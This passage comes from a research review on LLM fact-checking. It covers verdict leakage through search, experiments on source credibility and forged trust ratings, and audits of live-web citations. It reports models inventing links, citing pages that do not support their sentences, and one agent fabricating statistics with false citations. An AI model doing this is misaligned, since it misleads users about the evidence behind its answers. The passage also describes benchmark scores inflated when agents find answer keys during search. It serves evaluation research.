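The summaries raised macro-F1 by 233% on average, but this gain is hard to interpret because every summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict. The summary of the article that had rated the claim was among the top six 98% of the time, so a model could score well by finding that summary and copying the verdict, though Llama 3.2 3B mostly failed to do this. The average also gives most weight to models that started with low scores. Llama 3.2 11B improved by 336% and still scored below GPT-4o Search without summaries.

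DeVerna and colleagues conclude that models are limited more by their access to the right information than by their reasoning. Their results show that most models can use a finished fact-check, but not that a model given the underlying evidence without the verdict would reach the same conclusion as PolitiFact.

The GPT search models cited at least one source in just under two-thirds of their answers. They cited fact-checking sites most, then news outlets and government pages. PolitiFact was the most cited site, and FactCheck.org, Snopes, Wikipedia, the Associated Press and CNN also ranked high. NewsGuard, a company whose journalists score news sites for reliability, gave high scores to most of the cited sites it had rated.

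The sites also leaned left on a scale based on whether Democratic or Republican users had shared them on Twitter. The scale describes a site's audience rather than its content, and DeVerna and colleagues say the lean may reflect a link between accuracy and political leaning in the media as a whole. They rated websites but did not test whether the cited pages supported the answers.

### Claims from Community Notes

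PolitiFact covers mainly American politics, and many of its verdicts are years old. *COMMUNITYFACT* (Singh, Mujtahid and colleagues, 2026) uses a more recent and more international source, the Community Notes on the social network X. Volunteers write these notes to correct misleading posts, and X displays a note once contributors with differing viewpoints have rated it helpful.

Singh and colleagues took helpful notes from 2025 on politics and finance and had GPT-5.5 turn them into standalone claims. A claim is labeled false if the post asserted it and the note refutes it, and true if the note supports or asserts it. One false claim is that 55 million people are living in the United States on visas. The dataset has 15,992 claims in English, Spanish, French, Japanese and Portuguese. The most recent 3,578 form the test set, so that a system trained on the earlier claims is tested on later ones.

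Singh and colleagues' annotators independently judged 361 claims and agreed with the label 90.3% of the time. Some disagreements came from careless extraction, such as softening "the highest" to "among the highest", and others from contested matters such as the status of Kashmir. Because roughly one label in ten is open to dispute, a gap of two or three points between models is hard to interpret.

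Three of the ten models Singh and colleagues tested could search. The table gives their macro-F1 as a percentage. The last column gives their scores when they also received the links that the note's author had cited.

| Model | Claim only | With reasoning | With search | With search and the note's links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 38.1 | 54.8 | 75.6 | 77.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 68.0 | 67.0 | 78.1 | 77.5 |
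| Grok 4.3 | 53.9 | 71.6 | 83.8 | 85.8 |

GPT-5-nano's first score is no better than it would have got by labelling every claim true (38.6). Search helped all three models, and the weakest model with search beat every model without it. Reasoning helped less consistently. It added more than 16 points for GPT-5-nano and Grok, but it slightly lowered Gemini's score and also hurt both open Qwen3 models tested. These scores are averages, and results differed widely between languages. With search, GPT-5-nano scored 83.6 on Japanese finance and 59.5 on French finance, although each group has little more than 100 claims.

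The models and the note writers used different sources. In English, the writers often cited the US Justice Department, Congress and The Guardian on politics, and CNBC, Reuters and Walmart's corporate site on finance. They also cited Wikipedia and X itself. Gemini's most frequent sources included Google search pages, YouTube and Reddit. Singh and colleagues scored the overlap between the websites each model used and those cited in the notes, before and after giving the models the notes' links.

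| Model | Links per answer, search alone | Overlap, search alone | Links per answer, with the note's links | Overlap, with the note's links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 1.0 | 0.13 | 1.4 | 0.56 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.8 | 0.04 | 2.5 | 0.02 |
| Grok 4.3 | 21.9 | 0.62 | 13.9 | 0.94 |

Note writers averaged 1.9 links. Grok's overlap was high under ordinary search partly because 22 links will include more of the same websites than one link will. When given the notes' links, Grok cited fewer pages and GPT-5-nano cited more, and their accuracy rose significantly, by 2.0 and 1.5 points respectively. Gemini made little use of the links, and its accuracy did not improve.

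Singh and colleagues infer that the gains came from using the sources that people had found helpful. That inference rests on only three models, and there is a simpler explanation. The note determined the label, and its writer worked from those links, so they lead directly to the evidence behind the reference answer. Overlap with the note writers' sources also doesn't measure credibility, since their favourite sources include X.

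### When a search finds the published fact-check

A published fact-check contains the claim, the evidence and the verdict on one page. If a model finds that page during a test, a correct verdict may show only that it can find and read a fact-check. Researchers call this *leakage*. The score is then weak evidence of how the model will handle a claim that nobody has checked. Finding the page is not a problem when someone asks about an old rumour, since a link to a good fact-check is probably the most useful thing a model can offer.

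In DeVerna and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o Search linked to the exact PolitiFact article about the claim in 46% of its answers, and the mini version did so in 44%. Among answers with any link, the share was about 70%. The models could have read the article more often than this, because they may not cite every page they read. DeVerna and colleagues don't report accuracy separately for answers with and without that link, so it is unclear how much of GPT-4o's increase from 0.26 to 0.76 came from PolitiFact's own verdicts.

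In the 2024 AVeriTeC competition, a date-format error let pages published after the claim, including some fact-checks, into the collections for some of the 1,215 newer claims. Systems averaged 0.30 on the newer claims and 0.27 on the 1,000 unaffected ones, while the third-placed system scored 0.55 and 0.45. These differences give only a rough estimate of the effect of leakage, because the newer claims were easier in general, according to Schlichtkrull and colleagues, and only some of them had contaminated collections. The organisers have since released a corrected collection.

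The most detailed study of the problem, *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), concerns medical exam questions. It examined the search records of Tongyi DeepResearch, an open-source agent, for websites that host test questions, pages that repeat a question, and pages that also give its answer. On MedMCQA, an older and widely copied test, the agent found the answer to nearly a quarter of the questions. Google's Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing both question and answer for 60 of 100 questions from another test.

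Wang and colleagues estimate that scores are inflated by up to 4%. This matches the gap in their results on 149 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard general test, where the agent got 24.8% right overall and 20.8% right on questions for which its searches returned no suspicious websites. But the agent found an actual answer to only three of the 149 questions, so copied answers can explain at most half of that gap. On MedMCQA, the agent did better on the questions with no suspicious websites (90.2%) than overall (87.3%), presumably because those questions were easier. Comparing different sets of questions therefore can't isolate the inflation. The 4% figure is also a poor guide to fact-checking, where organisations publish verdicts so that people will find them.

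CommunityFact's split by date keeps the test claims out of the training portion but does not prevent leakage through search. The models searched the web in 2026 for claims from 2025, after X had displayed the notes and other sites had had months to write about the claims.

A model may also remember a fact-check from its training data. This effect seems to have been small for the PolitiFact claims, since no model scored above 0.38 without search or summaries, even though the verdicts had been online for up to 18 years. Cao and colleagues compared claims from before and after January 2025, the training cutoff of the winning system's model. The system scored 0.53 on the 330 older claims and 0.73 on the 22 newer ones. Memorised verdicts would have raised the score on the older claims, but 22 newer claims are too few to rule out memorisation. Cao and colleagues suspect that the newer claims scored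 higher because evidence on recent events is easier to find.

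## Experiments that set reliable and unreliable sources against each other

A model can reach a correct verdict without weighing the credibility of its sources, for example by following the longer page or the one it read first. To test whether credibility affected the verdict, researchers have to choose the pages themselves and then vary the information they give the model about who published them.

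### Building CONFACT

Ge and colleagues built CONFACT from 3,180 claims that fact-checkers had rated clearly true or clearly false, taking 566 from AVeriTeC and 2,614 from the larger FactCheckQA collection. GPT-4 turned each claim into a yes-or-no question. The researchers searched Google for each question during one week in September 2024 and archived the first ten results. GPT-4 then classified each page as supporting or refuting the claim in three ways: from its web address alone, from its text, and from its text after writing out its reasoning. The majority answer decided the label. For 611 claims, about one in five, the results included at least one page supporting the claim and at least one refuting it.

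Human annotators read a supporting and a refuting page for each of these claims and confirmed the conflict for 287. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.586, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This is below the 0.667 that Klaus Krippendorff suggested as the minimum for even tentative conclusions, although Ge and colleagues call it strong. Whether two pages contradicted each other was therefore partly a matter of opinion.

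The annotators also rated each source's credibility from 1 to 5. They gave 95.8% of mainstream news sources a neutral rating or better, and they trusted 69.8% of the misleading sources that Media Bias Fact Check flags as unreliable. The 69.8% figure probably counts neutral ratings as trust. More than a third of ratings for mainstream news were neutral, so some annotators may have been undecided about the misleading sources rather than fooled by them.

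### Three places to add credibility

A system can use a credibility rating when it collects pages, ranks passages, or writes the answer. Ge and colleagues tried all three with Llama 3.1, Qwen2 and Mistral, small open models with seven or eight billion parameters.

*Filtering* removes pages from low-credibility publishers before the system ranks anything. *Weighted ranking* adds credibility to relevance when the system selects the five passages that the model will read:

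score = relevance + 0.8 × credibility

Credibility scores range from 0 to 1. In a "hard" version of the formula, scores below 0.3 count as 0 and all others count as 1. The third option is a *background note*, which describes the publisher and appears next to each passage when the model writes its answer.

The notes came from Media Bias Fact Check when the site had an entry for the publisher. To cover other publishers, Ge and colleagues also tested generated background checks, a method that Michael Schlichtkrull had tried in 2024 on only 20 claims. A language model first assesses an outlet from ten of its headlines and its Wikipedia summary, then processes the results of 42 Google searches about it and writes a profile of its history, ownership, bias and failed fact-checks. The profile of Oxford University Press, for example, gives its founding date as 1586 and lists no failed fact-checks.

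When a model used generated profiles of outlets to rate their credibility as high, medium or low, about 70% of its ratings matched those of experts. Mistakes in the profiles can affect the fact-checking verdict. One profile wrongly described the website Tax Research UK as highly reliable, and the answering model followed the website instead of the fact-checkers at Full Fact on whether the British deficit had fallen under the Conservatives.

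### What the notes added

The table gives accuracy and macro-F1 (in percent) on the 287 claims for which people confirmed the conflict. The credibility ratings come from Media Bias Fact Check.

| Method | Llama 3.1 | Qwen2 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| *No credibility information* | | | |
| Direct answer | 70.0 / 63.8 | 77.7 / 67.8 | 76.0 / 67.9 |
| Majority vote over passages | 82.9 / 49.1 | 82.9 / 49.1 | 82.9 / 49.1 |
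| Told to ignore misleading passages | 69.7 / 57.9 | 80.1 / 70.0 | 77.4 / 71.2 |
| Reasoning before answering | 76.0 / 65.5 | 72.5 / 64.3 | 73.9 / 68.0 |
| *Credibility in collecting or ranking* | | | |
| Filtering | 69.3 / 63.0 | 77.7 / 67.8 | 76.3 / 68.2 |
| Weighted ranking | 67.3 / 60.5 | 73.9 / 61.7 | 73.5 / 64.1 |
| Weighted ranking, hard version | 69.0 / 62.9 | 73.2 / 61.5 | 74.2 / 66.0 |
| *Background notes* | | | |
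| Direct answer | 72.8 / 66.5 | 78.4 / 68.1 | 78.4 / 69.8 |
| Told to ignore misleading passages | 71.4 / 58.3 | 80.5 / 67.4 | 75.3 / 69.2 |
| Reasoning before answering | 78.4 / 66.1 | 72.5 / 67.8 | 77.0 / 72.4 |
| One answer per passage, then a final answer | 75.6 / 65.2 | 67.9 / 63.1 | 68.3 / 64.8 |

Majority voting has the highest accuracy only because it answers "no" to almost every question, which also gives it a low macro-F1. When the instructions were otherwise the same, adding the notes raised accuracy on direct answers by 0.7 to 2.8 points. With reasoning, the notes added nothing for Qwen2 and about three points for Mistral. Adding the notes made Mistral do worse when Ge and colleagues also told it to ignore misleading passages.

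These are small effects on a small dataset, where one percentage point is about three claims. Ge and colleagues report that Llama's macro-F1 rose by 10 points on the larger set of 611 claims, but the largest like-for-like gain in their results on that set is about three points. GPT-4o mini gained less than a point on either measure. Four researchers who tried 20 of the claims often answered "unsure" and were right about half the time, with or without notes.

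Source credibility may be unable to settle many of these conflicts. Su, Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents*, reused 400 CONFACT claims and labelled each source's trustworthiness. Only 167 of the claims had evidence from both a high-trust and a low-trust source. For the rest, a note on the publisher gives the model much less reason to choose one side.

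### Relevance against reliability

Weighted ranking gave lower accuracy than a direct answer in 21 of 24 comparisons, which covered both sets of claims, both versions of the formula, and both expert and generated ratings. The formula explains much of this. For example, a passage with a relevance of 0.9 from a publisher with a credibility of 0.2 scores 1.06, while a passage with a relevance of 0.4 from a publisher with a credibility of 0.9 scores 1.12. A reputable page that barely touches on the claim therefore ranks above a less credible one that addresses it directly. Since the model reads only five passages, every such page takes the place of actual evidence.

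Ge and colleagues suggest two other causes. One is that reducing a detailed description of a publisher to a single number loses information. The other is that a model may need to see the misleading page to recognise what the other pages are refuting. Filtering with expert ratings changed accuracy by less than a point, while filtering with the help of generated profiles lowered Llama's accuracy on the 287 claims by 5.6 points.

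*Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability* (Hwang, Park and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that checks sources from most to least reliable and stops when it has found four with relevant information, rather than adding reliability and relevance together. In a simulation with 1,000 sources, it answered 76.8% of questions correctly, compared with 68.9% when it used the four most reliable sources regardless of relevance.

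The system also works without a rating list, because it estimates reliability by cross-checking the sources:

1. It asks a set of factual questions and answers each one separately from every source's documents.
2. It takes a vote on each question, with all sources counting equally at first.
3. It sets each source's reliability to the share of its answers that agree with the winning answers, ignoring questions on which the source has nothing to say.
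4. It repeats the vote, giving more weight to the reliable sources, until the estimates settle.

One test question was when the eighth season of the television series *Shameless* began. Two sources gave November 2018 and one gave the correct date, November 2017. A majority vote produced 2018. The system had estimated reliabilities of 0.26 and 0.32 for the two wrong sources and 0.89 for the correct one, so the weighted vote produced 2017.

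Hwang and colleagues then estimated how often two politicians and an account on X told the truth, using Google News to check their statements. The estimated shares of true statements were fairly close to the actual shares: 0.18 against 0.17 for one politician, 0.54 against 0.61 for the other, and 0.66 against 0.74 for the X account. However, the politicians' statements came from PolitiFact, so leakage may have made their estimates more accurate.

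Cross-checking treats agreement between sources as a sign that a claim is true. That works in a simulation where each source makes its own mistakes, but a dozen outlets repeating the Pogba rumour would have made each other look reliable. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge a different weakness. The system estimates reliability in advance, so it would still rate a good source as reliable after someone hacked it.

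### The same text under a different name

CONFACT's pages differ in both content and publisher, so isolating the publisher's effect would require keeping the text the same and changing only the publisher's name. In early research, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) instead edited the text and withheld the web address and date. Their paper, *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, tested models such as GPT-4 and Llama 2 on pairs of passages with opposite answers to contentious questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. A passage's *win rate* was the share of pairings in which the model gave that passage's answer.

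The win rate rose substantially when a text opened with a line stating that it was about the question. Scientific references had no effect or slightly lowered the win rate, although people tend to find them persuasive. The models responded to relevance and were largely unaffected by signs of quality in the writing.

Language models respond to the publisher's name. Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, showed 12 models two versions of a news story with the same meaning, credited them to different outlets, and asked which version had the higher journalistic standards. If only the content mattered, the models would choose each outlet's version about half the time. Several models, mostly the larger ones, consistently favoured certain outlets, and models with strong preferences tended to favour the same ones. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026) describes similar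 built-in judgements about eight news outlets in models that read images.

Khan and colleagues repeated the experiment with real articles on 3,855 news events, each covered by a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning outlet. Most models chose the right-leaning article least often. When the researchers swapped the outlets' names, the choices shifted with the names, and the models chose right-leaning articles more often when they carried a left-leaning or centrist outlet's name. Telling the models not to favour any source made little difference and sometimes strengthened the preference.

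Some of these preferences are sensible. The models chose the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time when its name was on a health paper but only 19% of the time when it was on a computer vision paper, so they crudely account for whether a source suits the topic. The effect was weaker for news outlets. Preferences also depend on how a source's name is written. GPT-4.1 nano preferred Associated Press Fact Check in 80% of comparisons under its full name but 53% under its X handle, which suggests that an impostor with a convincing name could benefit from the real outlet's reputation.

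In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested how 13 open models decide which of two conflicting facts is true, a different task from choosing the better article. They invented people, buildings and events so that the models could not answer from memory. They then gave the model two tables that differed in a single value, such as a date of birth. They credited one table to, say, a government agency and the other to a social media user, and measured how much the attribution changed the probability of each answer.

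Eleven of the 13 models favoured government agencies and newspapers over named individuals and social media users, and government agencies ranked first overall. All of them gave more weight to newspapers with a higher circulation and social media accounts with more followers. Details about the author mattered much less, though most models slightly favoured people with academic titles, women and older people.

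Repetition could reverse the models' ranking of sources, and the repeated text mattered far more than the number of people behind it. When Schuster and colleagues showed the same social media user's table twice, all 13 models favoured it over the government's table, an average shift of 30 percentage points. Showing identical tables from two different users produced a shift of 34 points. When the researchers named both users above a single table, the shift was only six points and the models still favoured the government's table.

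This weakness may explain why Llama frequently favored three low-credibility sources over one authoritative source in the 50 wrong answers that Ge and colleagues read. Telling models to ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. Additional training combined with an instruction to consider credibility cut the effect of repetition by up to 79% in Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model.

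Source names also matter when an agent does its own searching. *Source Preference in the Wild* (2026) tested 12 agents on choices such as products, hotels and research papers. The agents chose the item from a preferred source about two-thirds of the time even when it met one requirement fewer than the item from a disfavoured source. When the item from the disfavoured source met one fewer, they almost never chose it. Supplying missing information about the items reduced the preference, which suggests that the agents partly used the source to fill gaps in what they knew.

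### Forged ratings

If a system relies on ratings, people have a reason to fake them. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026), in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, multiplied each document's relevance by a fixed weight for its type, from 0.95 for peer-reviewed papers and 0.90 for government pages to 0.30 for AI-generated text. They tested this on 120 health documents, including ten they had written to mislead. Over ten queries, the share of relevant documents among the top five rose from 48% to 72%. The share of misleading documents fell only from 32% to 28%, and it rose on two queries.

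Those documents were labeled accurately. An AI-generated page with a relevance of 0.8 scores 0.24, but the same page falsely labeled as peer-reviewed scores 0.76, above an equally relevant government page (0.72). Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon found that documents with forged labels were harder to push down the ranking, and they list a more rigorous test of forgery as future work.

Su and colleagues measured how false trust ratings affect models' verdicts. They gave models 1,584 claims with evidence marked high, medium, low or unknown trust, then swapped "high" and "low" while leaving every text and source name unchanged. The models had to give a verdict, state their confidence, and say whether they needed more evidence. Their confidence and requests for evidence almost always changed sensibly with the ratings, so that lower ratings made them less confident and more likely to ask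 for evidence.

On AVeriTeC claims, the swap also changed 7.6% of confident verdicts for the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, 10.5% for the 8-billion version, and 20.3% for Veri-R1, a model trained to verify claims. Veri-R1's figure reached 50% in one test. Most changes were to or from "not enough evidence", but some were reversals. In one case, raising the rating of one Facebook page turned "supported" into "refuted", while confidence stayed at 0.95.

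Su and colleagues argue that ratings should influence a model's confidence and its decision to search further, but not its verdict, because ratings can be out of date and attackers may be able to change them. CONFACT is based on the opposite view. If two pages contradict each other and nothing in the text settles the matter, the publishers' records may be the only basis for a verdict. A swap that reverses which page is trustworthy should then change the verdict.

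But that defence doesn't apply to most of the reversals. For one trained model, 74% of them occurred where the evidence included high-trust sources and no low-trust ones, so the swap only lowered ratings. If all the high-rated sources become equally doubtful, the model should withhold a verdict rather than adopt the opposite one.

Training can strengthen the dependence on ratings. After Su and colleagues trained the larger Qwen3 model on 311 claims, the swap changed 15.0% of its confident verdicts, up from 10.5% before training, even though the training never rewarded it for using the ratings. Every training claim with a low-trust source was false, so a low-trust label was enough to identify a false claim. Training on each claim with both the true and the swapped labels reduced the changes in the smaller model by 7% to 35% in four of six tests. It had no detectable effect on the larger model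 and did not reduce reversals in either model.

### Live search and credible sources that are wrong

Most of these experiments fix the evidence in advance. Su and colleagues let their models ask for more evidence but did not run the searches. A system on the live web could trace a rumour to its origin or look for a correction, so a model that fails on five fixed passages might succeed with a second query. It might also do worse, since its queries could return ten copies of the same story. The agents in *Source Preference in the Wild* searched, but they were not checking facts.

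None of the experiments changed only the publication date, so they can't show whether a model would prefer a later correction to an earlier report. The verdict on a claim about breaking news often depends on that choice.

The larger gap is that Ge and colleagues don't report how often the higher-rated page in CONFACT had the wrong answer, or how the models did on those claims. Without that breakdown, it is hard to distinguish a model that always chose the better-known publisher's answer from one that assessed the evidence. Schuster and colleagues' experiment can't fill the gap because its facts were invented, so an answer taken from the government's table was neither right nor wrong.

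## Large automated audits of citations on the live web

CONFACT and similar experiments give a model pages that researchers have collected in advance. Someone who asks ChatGPT about a claim instead gets an answer based on that day's search results, with links the model attaches. To audit such answers, researchers collect them in bulk, download the cited pages, and have a language model compare each page with the sentence that cites it. The largest of these audits scores more than 760,000 citations.

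The audits all cover more than fact-checking. Their questions come mostly from online forums and from tests of research agents, and few concern a disputed claim. The findings on broken links and unsupported sentences should still apply fairly well to fact-checking, because models use the same search tools and cite in the same way when they check facts. The findings on source quality apply less well, since a good source on tax law or bicycle repair differs from a good source on a rumour.

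### Dead links and invented links

The simplest test of a citation is whether the link opens. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, ran this test on more than 200,000 links. They looked up each dead link in the Wayback Machine, which stores old copies of web pages, and counted the page as real but gone if they found a copy and the link as invented if they didn't.

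Across ten systems compared on the same set of research questions, 5% to 18% of links didn't open, and 3% to 13% appeared to be invented. Deep-research agents invented 10.7% of their links on average, against 4.8% for models with ordinary search. The two agents tested differed widely, with Google's inventing 13.3% and OpenAI's 3.5%. About two-thirds of the OpenAI agent's dead links led to pages that had once existed.

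The Wayback Machine doesn't hold every page, so some of the links counted as invented were probably real pages that nobody had archived. Rao and colleagues call their figures lower bounds for other reasons, but this gap would inflate the count.

Dead links are also fairly easy to fix. When Rao and colleagues gave models a tool to test links before finalizing an answer, the share of links that failed to open fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1 and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The much smaller GPT-5 nano used the tool but kept proposing links the tool had flagged.

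A working link may still lead to a page that doesn't support the claim. In *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a benchmark of unsolved biomedical questions, three models produced 4,649 citations to papers that exist. Only 37.4% of those papers fully supported the claim, while 46.7% supported part of it and 15.9% didn't support it at all.

### From a working link to a supported sentence

In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) put each citation through three tests of increasing difficulty. They had 14 models write cited reports using a search tool, then extracted every sentence-link pair.

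1. *Link.* Does the address return a readable page?
2. *Relevance.* Is the page about the same topic as the sentence?
3. *Support.* Does the page bear out the sentence's facts, numbers and dates? A fact that is contradicted, missing or uncertain fails.

Software runs the link test, and an LLM judge runs the other two. The table gives the percentage of citations that passed each test for the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

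| Model | Link | Relevance | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7 | 95.7 | 76.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9 | 91.1 | 68.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3 | 92.3 | 58.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.2 | 89.8 | 58.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2 | 83.9 | 54.2 |
| Codex | 96.9 | 91.9 | 54.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.9 | 88.3 | 51.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1 | 80.7 | 48.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0 | 93.7 | 47.7 |
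| Gemini 3 Flash | 94.7 | 82.9 | 45.2 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3 | 87.4 | 38.9 |

Cited links nearly always lead to a page on the right topic, and a reader who clicks one may well stop checking there, but in about half of cases the page doesn't support the sentence that cites it. Newer models were not reliably better. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 23 points below Opus 4.5, and GPT-5.4 scored 11 points below GPT-5.2. The three open models tested often failed to produce a cited report.

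Two features of the method probably make the support scores too low. When a link ends a passage, the software assigns it to all the preceding sentences without links. If a model writes three sentences about Pogba and cites Reuters at the end to support only the last one, the first two count as failures unless the Reuters page also supports them. The relevance judge also receives only 5,000 characters of each page. Onweller and colleagues mention this limit only for relevance, but if it applied to the support test too, any fact further down a long article would have counted as missing.

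Onweller and colleagues mention 130 questions, but each model may have answered only about 30. Every success rate they report is a multiple of one-thirtieth, and some of those rates are impossible with 130 questions.

In an earlier medical audit, Kevin Wu and colleagues tested seven models in 2025 and found a similar problem. According to the summary in *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026), between 50% and 90% of responses were not fully supported by their sources, and about 30% of individual statements from GPT-4o with web search had no support. Fact-checkers often check health claims, so this result applies to their work more directly than most.

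### Statements without a link

A model can raise its citation accuracy by citing only when it is sure. *DeepResearch Bench* (2025), a set of 100 research tasks in English and Chinese, therefore reports both citation accuracy and the average number of supported citations per task, as *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026) explains. Perplexity's research agent had an accuracy of 90.2% and 31 supported citations per task, while Google's, built on Gemini 2.5 Pro, had 81.4% and 111. By those figures, Google's agent averaged roughly 25 unsupported citations per report and Perplexity's about three, but Google's gave the reader far more evidence.

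Neither number includes statements that have no citation. Hirsch and colleagues used 20 of the same tasks to study how agents pass material to each other, and also measured citation recall, which counts a missing citation as a failure. Recall was 58.7% for Nvidia's AI-Q, 28.5% for MS-Agent and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit. TrajectoryKit's reports were nevertheless competitive with MS-Agent's on a general measure of quality. TrajectoryKit's main agent often made up a precise statistic and cited a source that didn't contain it.

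*DREAM* (2026) reports a similar split for a research agent from Smolagents running on Claude Opus 4.6. The agent had the best scores for factuality, writing and reasoning of three open agents, but it scored only 4.8 for citation integrity because it rarely tied a claim to a particular source. Readers couldn't quickly verify a fact-check written like that, even if it were right.

Sometimes the model had found the evidence but didn't cite it. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) compared the claims in chatbots' answers with all the pages their searches had returned. Most grounded claims had support in a cited page, but a substantial share had support only in pages the answer didn't cite. Other claims matched none of the returned pages and may have come from the model's training. These were less factual than the grounded claims. An audit that covers only the cited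 pages can't distinguish a missing citation from an invented claim, and the two problems need different fixes.

### More searching, weaker support

Onweller and colleagues also tested two models under seven different limits on the number of tool calls, where each call is one use of the search tool. The table gives the percentage of citations that passed the support test.

| Maximum tool calls | 2 | 10 | 30 | 50 | 70 | 100 | 150 |
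|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 78.6 | 45.9 | 43.0 | 38.0 | 35.5 | 37.2 | 16.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.0 | 74.4 | 69.2 | 61.2 | 61.7 | 58.7 | 57.9 |

At every level, more than 90% of links opened and led to a relevant page, so the extra searches didn't turn up worse links. Onweller and colleagues conclude that the models had too much material to keep track of. This fits Hirsch and colleagues' finding that agents make far more mistakes when summarising several pages together than when summarising one.

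Report length is another possible explanation. A model that has searched 150 times is likely to write a longer report, with more sentences that combine information from several pages, and any single page is less likely to support such a sentence. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of reading more from the effect of writing more.

Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Verified Misguidance*, found a mild trend in the opposite direction. In answers with up to five citations, 33.7% of citations misrepresented the page, compared with 28.2% in answers with more than 20. But they pooled ten models with very different habits, so the trend may only reflect which models cite most. Onweller and colleagues ran a better test by changing the limit while keeping the model the same, but they tested only two models.

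The left end of the table matters most for fact-checking, since checking a single fact usually takes only a few searches. But GPT-5.4's score fell 33 points between two calls and ten, so a claim that needs more searches could get much less reliable citations than a simple one.

### The suitability matrix

All the tests described so far would pass an accurate quotation from a bad source. Seo and colleagues built the CiteTrace dataset to measure both whether cited sources support a model's answers and how good those sources are. They took 11,200 questions from 28 communities on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and put them to ten models from five companies between 26 March and 9 April 2026. About 400 of the questions resemble fact-checks because they come from Skeptics, a community where people ask whether widely repeated claims are true.

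The models produced 1.27 million citations. After removing pages they couldn't download and sentences they couldn't assess, Seo and colleagues had 761,495 left. GPT-4o mini, as the judge, helped to score each one from 1 to 5 in three ways, and a score of 1 or 2 counts as a failure:

- *Fidelity* measures how well the citing sentence reflects the page.
- *Suitability* measures how well the type of source suits the subject.
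- *Alignment* measures whether the page's purpose fits the question. An advertisement cited for a plain fact scores 1.

The judge classifies the page by subject and by type of publisher, and a fixed matrix assigns the suitability score from those two labels.

| Subject of the page | Official body | Research paper | News | Wiki or forum | Blog or social media | Company |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
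| Medicine | 5 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Law | 5 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Finance | 5 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Education | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Science | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Code and data | 4 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Technology | 5 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Society and work | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Shopping and travel | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Everyday life | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |

A forum gets the top score for programming, because programmers there test each other's answers, but the bottom score for medicine. Ten people with relevant expertise rated each row independently, and their consensus was always less than two points from the matrix's score.

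The matrix works much less well for news. Sport belongs under everyday life, so the BBC's and Mehr's articles on Pogba would both score 4 as news. A fan's blog would also score 4, while Manchester United's statement would score 3 because a football club is a company. No source can fail in the last three rows. There is no row for politics, so a blog about immigration would pass if the judge classified it under society but get the lowest score if the judge classified it under law. A fact-checking benchmark could also score source and subject together, but it would need different rows and some measure of each outlet's record.

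The judge also classifies the subject of the cited page rather than the subject of the question. If a model cited a cooking blog in answer to a medical question, the judge could classify the blog as everyday life, and the citation would score 4.

### Faithful to poor sources, unfaithful to good ones

Overall, 30.6% of citations failed on fidelity, 27.1% on suitability and 5.1% on alignment. The failures were largely independent of one another, and only 0.42% of citations failed all three. An audit that measured only support would therefore have missed most of the unsuitable sources.

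In most of the fidelity failures, which made up 24.5% of all citations, the judge couldn't find the sentence's main claim on the page. The sentence contradicted the page in only 1.1% of citations. Seo and colleagues give these a score of 3, which isn't a failure, because a reader can still find the relevant passage. That choice suits a study of whether readers can trace a claim, but in a fact-check, reversing a finding is one of the worst possible errors. Another 7.1% overstated the page, for instance by dropping "may" or "preliminary". Counting contradictions and overstatements as failures would raise the failure rate to 38.8%.

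The table gives the failure rates by model, along with the share of citations that went to official bodies and to blogs or social media. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Fidelity failures | Suitability failures | Official bodies | Blogs and social media |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.3 | 30.1 | 12.8 | 31.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13.1 | 31.7 | 11.8 | 34.5 |
| Sonar Reasoning Pro | 18.0 | 31.5 | 13.3 | 36.2 |
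| Gemini 3 Flash | 30.0 | 33.5 | 13.3 | 33.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 33.1 | 30.1 | 12.3 | 32.9 |
| Sonar | 34.1 | 30.0 | 15.8 | 33.7 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 40.5 | 24.8 | 19.8 | 26.7 |
| GPT-5 | 42.3 | 8.0 | 41.8 | 5.3 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning | 42.6 | 24.6 | 19.3 | 26.0 |
| GPT-5 mini | 44.9 | 14.3 | 31.2 | 13.0 |

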